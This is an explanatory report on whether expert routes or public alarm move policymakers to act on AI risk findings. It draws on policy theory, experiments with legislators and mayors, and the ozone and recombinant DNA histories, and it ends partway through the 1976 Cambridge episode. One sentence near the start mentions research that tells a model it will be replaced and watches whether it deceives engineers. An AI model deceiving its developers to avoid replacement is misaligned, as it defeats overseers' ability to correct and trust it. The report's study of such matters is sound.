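# How expert opinion and public alarm shape policymakers' responses to AI risk research

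## How can a research finding reach a policy decision?

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Some findings preceded hearings, new institutes and binding rules, while others drew no visible response from governments. A finding may influence officials through people they regard as technically competent, such as scientists, advisers, evaluators and laboratory staff (the expert route). It may also influence them through voters' concern, press coverage, campaigns and elections (the public route). How much each route affects policy is an open empirical question. The answer matters to a researcher with an alarming result, who has to decide whether to brief a ministry, call a newspaper or do both.

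### What AI risk research produces

Much of the research consists of model evaluations, in which testers give a model a set of tasks and record what it can do. Testers usually evaluate frontier models, the most capable models at the time. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. For example, testers might compare volunteers who plan a laboratory procedure with the model to volunteers who use only a search engine. Other researchers run experiments on model behaviour. They might give a model a message that engineers will soon replace it and watch whether it deceives them. Forecasters ask specialists for dates and probabilities. Incident reports describe harms and near misses outside the laboratory.

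The groups that produce this research differ in their access to models and in what they could lose from the findings. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can test their models before anyone else has access, and they also sell them. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models for ministers, largely by agreement with the companies. University groups mostly study models the companies have released. Independent evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit, test some models by arrangement with the developers and publish their own reports.

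### The expert route

Suppose testers at a government institute find that a new model substantially helps biology students plan work with a dangerous virus. On the expert route, the company's safety staff and a few civil servants hear of it first, often before publication. The minister cannot repeat the test, so someone has to vouch for it, perhaps a chief scientific adviser or a panel of outside biologists. If she acts, she can defend her decision and has some protection from blame if an accident follows. She also takes a risk, because a second test may not reproduce the result and no voter asked her to spend time on it.

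The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how expert advice acquires power. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on expertise and international policy, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge within it. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a common policy project. In Haas's account, officials who do not understand a problem cannot tell where their own interests lie, so they turn to these specialists to interpret it. If the specialists then gain power inside ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem becomes part of the institution.

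Haas also observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, officials have tended to settle the issue on its political merits. He reported that his contributors disagreed about when officials defer to experts. Those who drew on organisation theory expected officials to defer to anyone who could offer credible technical advice, while those who drew on the political literature expected leaders to defer only to advice that served ends they already had. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most later work had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. Single cases are a poor guide to how often expert communities try to influence a government and fail.

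Research can also fail to influence policy for more mundane reasons. A ministry may lack the time or skill to digest a technical report, or the researchers may write too abstractly for anyone to use it. Boswell, in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, a study centred on immigration policy, lists both among the standard explanations for ignored research, along with electoral pressure.

### The public route

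On the public route, reporters and campaigners learn of the virus result at about the same time as the ministry, or sooner. Editors and the scientists they quote vouch for it. Sometimes a current or former employee of the company also vouches for it by saying publicly that the company's work is dangerous (an insider warning). The minister now stands to gain credit with voters, or at least relief from hostile headlines, by restricting the company. But by the next election, voters may have lost interest while the company still has a grievance against her.

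Whether a finding affects policy depends much on the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. A poll that asks whether governments should regulate AI measures opinion, while one that asks people to name the most important problem facing the country comes closer to measuring salience. An official can safely disappoint a large majority if its members will vote on something else. In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025), Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, attributed the heavier regulation of health care partly to its political salience. On AI, he said that lawmakers have some idea what the companies want but find it difficult to know what the public wants.

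The public route can therefore fail because nobody picks up the story, because public concern never becomes prominent, or because officials misread that concern. Officials may also respond to the wrong thing if the version that spreads differs from what the researchers found. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a forum post that leans towards addressing officials and experts, warns that once the public divides into camps for and against safety, working with the party on the other side becomes harder. The post also presents the counterargument that efforts to persuade policymakers have not got far enough, so voters must supply the incentive.

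Public concern often rises after a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. *After Disaster*, by the public policy scholar Thomas Birkland, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His 1998 study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, which often try to expand the issue or contain it. The effect varies with the kind of event and with who already works in the field. An oil spill has visible victims and a known culprit, while an evaluation report usually describes a harm that has not happened. On Birkland's account, the report would therefore be a weak focusing event unless an incident or a dramatic disclosure makes the danger visible.

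### Where the routes meet

The two routes are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Reporters covering an alarming result ask scientists whether it is sound, so voters hear the experts' judgement through the press. Public alarm can also increase experts' influence. Haas wrote that policymakers often seek expert help only after a crisis or shock disrupts their habits. He added that a scientific report can itself create the shock when it reaches the news, because it then gets the attention of the public and policymakers at the same time.

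John Kingdon, whose 1984 book on agenda-setting is among the most cited works on the policy process, explained why timing matters so much in policymaking. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes his three streams, which run through government more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, policies developed by specialists inside and outside government, and politics, which includes the national mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, and a policy entrepreneur, someone willing to spend time and money on the cause, joins a problem to a ready solution while politicians are receptive. Kingdon built on an older model in which organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

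A finding that a model gives dangerous uplift belongs to what Kingdon called the problem stream, and it does not specify what a minister should do. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can weigh the options from scratch, so somebody has to prepare a solution beforehand. In their account, many policy windows open, but most close before anyone uses them. This suggests a division of labour in which public alarm opens the window and experts supply the solutions. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) similarly assigns separate sets of actors to Kingdon's streams, with epistemic communities among them.

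Kingdon's framework arguably describes past decisions better than it predicts future ones. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but judged that only 334 of them applied it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that people who use the framework use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean.

Officials respond to more than expert advice and public concern. In *The Politics of Expertise*, Posner and Conlan describe four pathways through the US federal government: pluralist, partisan, expert and symbolic. The pathways differ in whether mobilisation is specialised or mass, and in whether it relies on organisations or ideas. The public route roughly covers the partisan and symbolic pathways. The pluralist pathway, in which organised interests bargain with officials, falls outside both the expert and public routes and is active in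 AI policy. Parinandi named large technology companies as the main entrepreneurs behind state laws meant to attract investment, and consumer groups as those behind laws meant to protect the public. Industry opposition may therefore be why a government does nothing about a finding, regardless of expert advice or public feeling.

### Five steps of policy response

"Policy response" here means what officials do after a finding, ranked by how far it commits them. Landry's *Climbing the Ladder* similarly ranks the use of social science in six rising stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. The steps below track officials' actions rather than the progress of the research.

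| Step | What officials do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | Request briefings, hold hearings | A US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive in May 2023 |
| 2. Public statement | Name the danger on the record | Governments at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 signed a declaration on AI risks |
| 3. Proposal | Introduce a bill or draft a rule | US state legislators introduced bills, never adopted, about algorithms that deny people health insurance because of a genetic profile |
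| 4. Adopted rule | Bring a binding text into force | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results |
| 5. Enforcement | Investigate, fine or halt | Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data |

Policy decisions can be reversed, as when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Not every decision is a response to a research finding; the Italian order, for instance, was based on privacy law.

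A study's result can depend on which step of the policy process it measures. A legislator can easily give a speech, but a law needs a majority and enforcement needs staff and money. For example, a frightening newspaper story might produce two hundred speeches and no law in the same year that an unreported technical briefing leads a ministry to add one testing requirement to an existing rule. A researcher who counted speeches that year would conclude that public alarm moves officials, while one who counted rules would credit the experts, even though both counts were accurate.

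Parinandi and his co-authors identified 181 AI bills in US states from 2018 to 2022, including bills that never passed. States were less likely to adopt AI policy when inflation or unemployment rose, which Parinandi took as a sign that lawmakers feared blame for policies that voters might connect with lost jobs. If he is right, public concern held back AI policy, and a study of enacted laws alone could easily have missed this. The data end in 2022, however, so they offer little evidence of how officials behaved once voters were familiar with chatbots.

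### Why cause is hard to establish

A finding caused a policy if, without the finding, the policy would have come later, in a weaker form or not at all. Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so the usual substitute is to look for signs that officials used the research. But "use" can mean several quite different things.

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use social science, listed seven meanings of "research utilization" in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Three broad kinds of use matter most for AI. In direct use, a finding helps to settle a particular decision. In conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment, ideas from research gradually influence how officials think about a problem. In symbolic use, officials cite research to support a position they already hold, or commission it to deflect criticism.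 Weible (2008) similarly divides the literature on information in policymaking into instrumental use, political use and learning over long periods.

Weiss thought direct use of research was uncommon and mostly limited to low-level, narrow decisions. It requires, among other things, a well-defined decision, officials with authority to make it, and clear, firmly supported findings that arrive at the right time and do not conflict with strong political interests. Competent researchers still dispute many findings about AI risk, so few meet all of those conditions. Conceptual use seems to be more typical. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes Weiss's 1977 statement that "Government officials use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to ...". The William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence* describes researchers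 who followed US federal policymakers over time and also found conceptual use where many people would expect direct use. Weiss had reservations about conceptual use because wrong generalisations can spread in the same way as sound ones, and sensational studies can crowd out important work.

Counting references to research in official documents is an unreliable way to measure its influence. Direct use may leave both a citation and a changed decision. Conceptual use can change a decision years later with no citation at all, so a count would miss it. Symbolic use produces citations without having changed anything, so a count would mistake it for influence.

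Boswell argues that research also has a symbolic use, which gives it a value to officials apart from its content. It can legitimise an agency by making its decisions look well founded, and it can substantiate a policy preference against rivals. This would explain why governments keep paying for research they ignore, which electoral pressure and lack of capacity do not. British civil service spending on policy research reached about £1.4 billion a year in the early 2000s. A minister who already wanted to restrict AI companies could cite the virus result in her speech, and observers could mistake the speech for evidence of the expert route.

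A second difficulty is that the two routes often operate at the same time. If a report reaches the front pages and the minister's advisers in the same week, either could explain a rule adopted the following month. Nor does an absence of public demand show that public opinion had no influence. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* describes the US executive order and export controls as actions that "seem to be independent of voter opinion", but this is an impression, and the same post notes that officials have an incentive to avoid future controversies. An official who acts early because she expects voters to be angry later is responding to the public, although no poll taken at the time would reveal it.

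Better comparisons help somewhat. Haas's contributors compared countries where expert communities were active with countries where they were not, and followed the same officials over time. Statistical work on larger samples has a similar problem. Parinandi's team tested whether US states copied AI laws from one another and found no evidence that they did, but he cautioned that the standard measure cannot distinguish a state that copies its neighbour from one that reaches the same idea independently at the same time. An experiment tests influence more directly, because the researcher can give one group of officials evidence and another group a report of voters' views, then compare what they do. But experiments usually record only a stated opinion or a request for more information, which is low on the scale of policy response.

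## Do officials in general respond more to evidence or to voters?

Field experiments on subjects other than AI show that officials respond both to research findings and to information about what their voters want. They do not show which matters more, because each of the best-known studies tested only one of the two. They are more useful for identifying the conditions under which officials act on what they learn, and most of those conditions are harder to meet for AI risk than for the policies in the experiments.

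### Research on cheap, popular policies

The clearest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil, where voters directly elect mayors, who have wide powers over local affairs. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor presented trials of such letters, including one in Peru in which a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they used reminders.

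In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent the letters. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3, 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points). The average effect across everyone invited, including those who did not attend, is roughly 4 points. Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously sensitive politically. Mayors had also told the researchers beforehand that they wanted more tax revenue, so the research served an aim they already had. The team could not rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

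Mayors barred by term limits from running again were as likely to attend as the others, and there was no clear sign that they were less likely to adopt the letters. If mayors had acted mainly to get reelected, one would expect a weaker response from those who could not run. But only about 16% of the mayors were in their last term, too few to settle the question.

Unlike mayors, legislators must take positions on hundreds of bills they have no time to study. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked as an intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed US state legislature and briefed 76 legislators one to one. He chose four of sixteen veterans' bills at random for each legislator, explained what each bill would change and cost, and left a short research report. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. This difference of about 5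 percentage points is an increase of about 60% from a low base.

These briefings had little effect on legislators who seldom supported the sponsor's other bills. Among those with an average record of support, they raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, and the effect was larger still among the sponsor's closest allies. Zelizer considers this pattern only suggestive, since he could not randomise who agreed with whom. It implies that briefings mostly help legislators act on sympathies they already have.

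Legislators responded to the content of the briefings, not just to the reminder that a bill existed. One of the sixteen bills contained a drafting error that its sponsor admitted, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. Briefed legislators were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is the only case in the experiment where bad news about a proposal could reduce support.

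### The messenger and the party

A follow-up in the same legislature tested whether the source of a briefing matters. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) had a caucus staffer and a citizen advocate each meet face to face with assigned legislators and give them the same information on veterans' bills. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points after adjustment for which bills he covered, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. In three other experiments in a northern state, emails and letters from professional lobbyists for colleges did not lead legislators to post more supportive tweets, though some may never have read the messages.

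Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates. That is plausible, but they compared only one staffer with one advocate. The staffer had also delivered the previous year's briefings, which, according to the dissertation, Zelizer gave himself. Some of the difference may be due to his skill at explaining bills.

Credibility also depends on party. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, traced citations to scientific papers in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from ideological think tanks. Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science under Democratic as under Republican control. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, it cited on average 196 more papers in the following two-year term. The two sides shared only 5 to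 6% of the papers they cited, less than half the share expected by chance. In one matched pair of think-tank reports on the minimum wage, the left-leaning report cited work on who gains from an increase, and the right-leaning report cited work on lost jobs. They had one paper in common out of 62. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science* gives a similar figure for overall overlap, 6.7%, from a follow-up by two of the same researchers.

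Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people in and around US government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. About 96% of the Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of the Republicans. Both figures were well above those for ordinary voters of the same party, so a poll of Republican voters would understate how much Republican officials trust scientists.

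Boswell's work on symbolic use suggests that a citation is weak evidence of influence, and the minimum-wage reports look more like the work of advocates gathering support than of officials changing their minds. Scientists may also choose subjects that interest Democrats more, which would leave Republicans with less to cite. Even so, the pattern suggests that if one party becomes closely associated with a finding about AI, the other may cite different research.

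### How officials weigh uncertain results

The mayors and state legislators heard about results that few people disputed. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) examined responses to less certain evidence. Their 400 respondents came mostly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers.

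Each respondent estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment, saw new results, and then estimated again. If the first estimate is *m* and the new result is *y*, the second estimate can be written as *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*), where *k* is 0 for someone who ignores the result and 1 for someone who adopts it outright. Under Bayes' rule, the correct value of *k* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the variance of the person's initial belief and *b* is the variance of the new result. An official should therefore change her estimate a lot if she was unsure to begin with and the new result is precise, and hardly at all if she was confident and the result is imprecise.

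Vivalt and Coville found two departures from this rule. Respondents moved further when the programme did better than they had expected than when it did worse. They also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval, although the estimate of this neglect was noisy and in some tests indistinguishable from zero. Vivalt and Coville calculated that respondents ended up with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than the evidence warranted. The study did not detect more bias in policymakers than in researchers, but policymakers started out more confident while reporting less familiarity with the programmes. The exact sizes should be treated with caution, because the exercise was hard to do with slider bars and only 55% of the values of *k* fell between 0 and 1.

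Hjort and colleagues found the same weakness in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. These officials valued research enough to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results of one study. They gave more weight to larger studies, but not nearly enough. One study of an early childhood programme, from Colombia, was about 11 times the size of another from Jamaica. Under standard assumptions it deserved about 11 times the relative weight, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times. The researchers found no tilt towards good news, so that bias is less well established than the neglect of precision.

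For AI, the neglect of precision matters more. If officials behave as these respondents did, they would give a result from a small test almost as much weight as one from a large test, whether it was alarming or reassuring. It is less clear how a taste for good news would apply, since a minister counting on AI for economic growth would not welcome evidence of danger, but one who already wants to restrict the companies might. Vivalt and Coville also found a partial remedy for the neglect of precision. People judged precision better from the sample size than from the equivalent confidence interval.

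### What officials do when they learn what voters think

Legislators are often badly informed about their own voters too. In the summer of 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results from their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with district opinion. This is the strongest experimental evidence that public opinion influences officials, because the study measured a real vote on public money.

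Like the briefings on veterans' bills, though, Butler and Nickerson's experiment tested the effect of information. Shortly before a vote on the budget, they told New Mexico legislators something the legislators did not know about voters' views on it. They did not make anyone in the state care more about the budget.

Officials may not seek out information about public opinion. In a later field experiment, Kalla (2018, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*) found that most state legislators did not care about learning public opinion and therefore misperceived it. The two results are compatible if legislators use a poll that arrives when they need it but do not look for one.

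David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates from opinion surveys. Politicians of both parties believed their constituents were much more conservative than they actually were, and Republicans were further off than Democrats. Broockman and Skovron suggested that politicians were generalising from the people who contact them, since Republican citizens had recently been more likely to do so. An official who judges public concern about AI from her correspondence may be hearing mostly from campaigners, enthusiasts and people with a commercial interest.

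Contact from voters may still have an effect that contact from organisations lacks. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them.

Experiments cannot show whether public opinion shapes policy over decades. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure this in 2014 using 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they recorded whether the government adopted it within four years, how much support it had among middle-income and affluent Americans, and which major interest groups favored or opposed it. Taken alone, the preferences of middle-income Americans predicted policy. When the model also included the affluent and interest groups,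 the coefficient for middle-income Americans fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, all on a common scale.

Many readers took this to mean that ordinary voters have no influence, but critics disputed this. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, and their preferences in the data correlated at about 0.78. Omar Bashir argued that with predictors so closely related, the method could badly underestimate the middle group's influence. He also pointed out that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that when the two groups disagreed, the middle got its way nearly as often as the affluent. Peter Enns argued that the more the affluent favour a policy, the more the middle tends to favour it too, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still give middle-income voters much of what they wanted,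 by coincidence.

The critics weaken the claim that voters have no influence, but they do not show that voters get their way. The study is also of limited use for AI because it contains no measure of what scientists thought. It compares the influence of voters with that of wealthy people and organised groups, so it offers little evidence on how voters compare with experts. It also covers only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, which leaves out most of the technical rules that governments make without public attention.

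### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper asked why company managers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan usually got the takeover laws they wanted, whichever party governed. He attributed their success to the issue's low salience. Few voters follow takeover law, so a politician gains nothing by mastering it or by fighting the managers over it. Officials and journalists defer to the people who understand the subject, most of whom work for the companies. Working groups and technical committees, where managers are well represented, then make much of the decision.

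These advantages shrink when voters start to follow an issue. Reporters learn the subject, parties compete for credit, and a minister can win votes by overruling an industry, even if the industry says she does not understand its business. Culpepper's contrasting case was executive pay, where public anger made it much harder for managers to keep politicians out of the issue.

Experts have influence in quiet politics, but the best-placed experts usually work for the regulated firms. This is especially true of frontier AI, because company staff see a model before anyone else does. An independent evaluator with an unwelcome result has technical competence but is in a weaker position, because the companies can answer her with their own experts, and neither the minister nor the voters are paying enough attention to judge between them.

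Applied to AI, Culpepper's argument predicts that as long as few voters follow the subject, governments will act on a finding mainly when the companies can accept the remedy, such as a voluntary test or a duty to report. If public attention rises and stays high, costly and binding rules become more likely even if the companies object. Those rules may then reflect voters' fears more than the research findings. If attention fades after a law passes, the companies should regain influence when officials write the technical standards and decide whom to inspect. A costly rule adopted against united industry opposition while the public was indifferent would count against the argument, as would a long period of intense public concern in which the companies kept getting what they wanted.

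Culpepper later qualified the idea that public attention hurts business. In a 2020 article with Kathleen Thelen on companies such as Amazon, he argued that consumers who depend on a service can become its tacit allies, which makes politicians wary of regulating it. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, and some may side with the developers when a proposed rule threatens a product they like.

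### How far the results carry over to AI

The studies measured very different outcomes, and only some of them reach the higher steps of policy response.

| Study | Subject | Outcome measured | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjort and colleagues | Tax reminder letters | Use of letters 15–24 months later | Adopted rule |
| Zelizer | Veterans' bills | Cosponsorship | Proposal |
| Vivalt and Coville | School enrolment programmes | Estimates of a programme's effect | None |
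| Furnas and colleagues | All policy fields | Citations in documents | Attention |
| Butler and Nickerson | State spending | Votes in the legislature | Adopted rule |
| Gilens and Page | 1,779 national policy questions | Adoption within four years | Adopted rule |

None of the studies measured enforcement. Their effect sizes are also not comparable, because a five-point effect on cosponsorship is not equivalent to a five-point effect on roll-call votes.

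The evidence experiments are hard to apply to AI mainly because AI policy faces organised opposition. No organised group opposes reminder letters. In the legislature where Zelizer worked, 579 lobbyists had registered on behalf of 737 groups, but none represented veterans, so legislators had few sources of information besides his briefings. A legislator considering a bill on frontier models will hear evidence from the companies as well as the researchers. Because Zelizer's briefings filled a gap, their effect is probably close to the largest that information can have.

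Disagreement among experts is a separate problem. The instructor in Brazil could present several trials with similar results, and nobody then argued that they were invalid. None of the experiments described here gave officials a contested result along with the objections to it, so they offer only indirect evidence about how officials respond to AI risk findings, which are typically contested. Officials' neglect of precision suggests that they might take such a result too seriously at first. Haas's observation about divided experts suggests that they would later fall back on politics. A field experiment on AI messages to state legislators is more directly relevant.

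Evidence and voters both have less influence on officials when the harm is still in the future. A mayor who sends reminder letters can expect the money within her term, and New Mexico's voters could see what the state spent. Much of the harm that AI researchers describe has not happened, and if a rule prevents it, voters will see no result to reward. An official would be certain to lose money or an industry's goodwill now, for a benefit she may never be able to demonstrate. This probably weakens the influence of voters more than that of evidence, because voters have to notice a danger before they can reward anyone for dealing with it. Specialists can at least describe a harm in advance, but the Brazilian and veterans' experiments give little reason to think that a good description is enough when the remedy is expensive.

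## Which came first in earlier disputes over technology, expert agreement or public alarm?

In the disputes over ozone, recombinant DNA and nuclear winter, scientists raised the alarm before they agreed. Governments adopted binding rules on ozone and recombinant DNA while the evidence was still incomplete, but they did very little about nuclear winter. How burdensome the remedy was seems to explain this difference better than whether experts or the public moved first.

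### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone, so the hypothesis was based on laboratory chemistry and calculation.

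Without waiting for measurements, Molina and Rowland called for a complete ban on further CFC releases at a press conference that September, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. Working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, they warned that a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

The fullest account of what companies did next is *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), written by people who had helped to run the ozone treaty. It tends to give environmental science generous credit. For example, it links the end of American plans for supersonic airliners to a 1975 report, although Congress had cut off the money in 1971.

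Andersen and colleagues report that few scientists publicly supported the warning at first. CFC manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade journal suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. But spray cans did not need CFCs, and the alternatives were cheaper. SC Johnson, and later Gillette, broke with the rest of the industry and advertised their products as safe for ozone. There were boycotts and bans in Oregon, Berkeley and Ann Arbor. Almost every American company had switched by 1978, when federal agencies banned non-essential CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products.

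In the dispute over CFCs, expert agreement came after the boycotts but before the ban. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, according to the reference site History of Information. The Academy advised the government that it could wait up to two years before regulating, but federal agencies announced a phase-out within weeks. Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage* notes that there was no experimental sign of depletion when the bans began, so the agencies were still acting on a prediction.

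The 1978 ban is weak evidence that either expert opinion or public alarm alone moves policymakers, because consumers and companies had already done much of what it required and the Academy had given officials a scientific defence. Most European governments had access to the same science but did not ban CFC sprays, though Sweden and the Netherlands did. European manufacturers said that substitutes were unavailable, even though they were selling CFC-free sprays in the United States.

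Refrigerators, solvents and foams were harder to change than spray cans, and progress stalled. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* attributes this to a powerful industry lobby, the Reagan administration's hostility to environmental law and shifting estimates of ozone loss. The Academy's reports put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984. Experts still accepted the mechanism, but its effect looked less serious, and many Americans thought they had solved the problem by giving up spray cans.

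In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring for several years. According to OpenMind, this surprised researchers, who had expected the loss to be spread evenly over the planet. Joseph Farman, who led the British team, held news conferences and blamed CFCs with more confidence than his evidence supported. Japanese scientists had reported the same seasonal loss a year earlier, but they didn't recognise its importance or tell policymakers, and their report drew no response. The contrast suggests that a finding needs someone to explain it to outsiders, though the British also had measurements over a much longer period.

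The "ozone hole" focused attention on ozone loss before scientists knew what caused the hole. Some thought that unusual winds or solar activity might be responsible. On 16 September 1987, 24 nations and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Research aircraft were still flying through the hole at the time. Their measurements, which strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs, became public two weeks later, and an international panel endorsed that explanation in March 1988.

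People who followed the talks disagree about whether the ozone hole influenced the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said that delegates set it aside because its cause was unknown. The policy scholar Edward Parson gave more weight to a 1986 international scientific assessment, which showed that continued growth in CFC use would eventually cause serious ozone losses even without the hole. Public pressure was also rising that year, as 79 environmental groups demanded a complete phase-out and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging. Delegates could have left the hole out of their calculations while knowing that voters at home were worried about it.

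Industry's position had also softened. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had suspended its search for substitutes in the early 1980s but accepted the need for international limits in 1986. The following year, a team of experts convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that replacements would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. CFCs sold for less than $2 a kilogram, so even the more expensive replacements would add little to the price of a refrigerator.

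The treaty also let governments start with modest limits and tighten them later, so a government could sign in 1987 without relying entirely on one explanation of the ozone hole. Andersen and colleagues call the first controls "meagre", but the parties later amended the treaty five times to cover more substances.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, often by inserting it into bacteria that copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment combining *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, with a monkey virus able to turn human cells in culture malignant. Microbiologists who heard of it urged him to stop, and he did. Their field had more experience of the danger than biochemistry did. Many early recombinant DNA researchers had trained in biochemistry and knew little about controlling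 infection, according to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*.

Berg then became the leading advocate of caution. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories agreed that a pause was sensible, while acknowledging that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,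 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. Some lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports the conclusion that most work could proceed if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions would start strict and loosen as researchers learned more. At the lowest level, staff would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while the highest level required airlocks, showers and tested strains unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

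The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use weakened bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who disobeyed, but it had no such power over private companies.

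This is the clearest case of expert agreement coming before public alarm. Researchers went from a warning to a rule in two years, without any known injury and before the general public was much involved. Most of the scientists who would have to follow the rule accepted it because it let them resume work. Officials had acted quickly on a risk that proved much smaller than some experts had feared. Within a few years, according to the National Library of Medicine, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

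The public became involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, recounts that several Harvard biologists objected and that worried scientists invited a city councillor to observe the university's review. On 8 June 1976 a local weekly ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long picked fights with the university, called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

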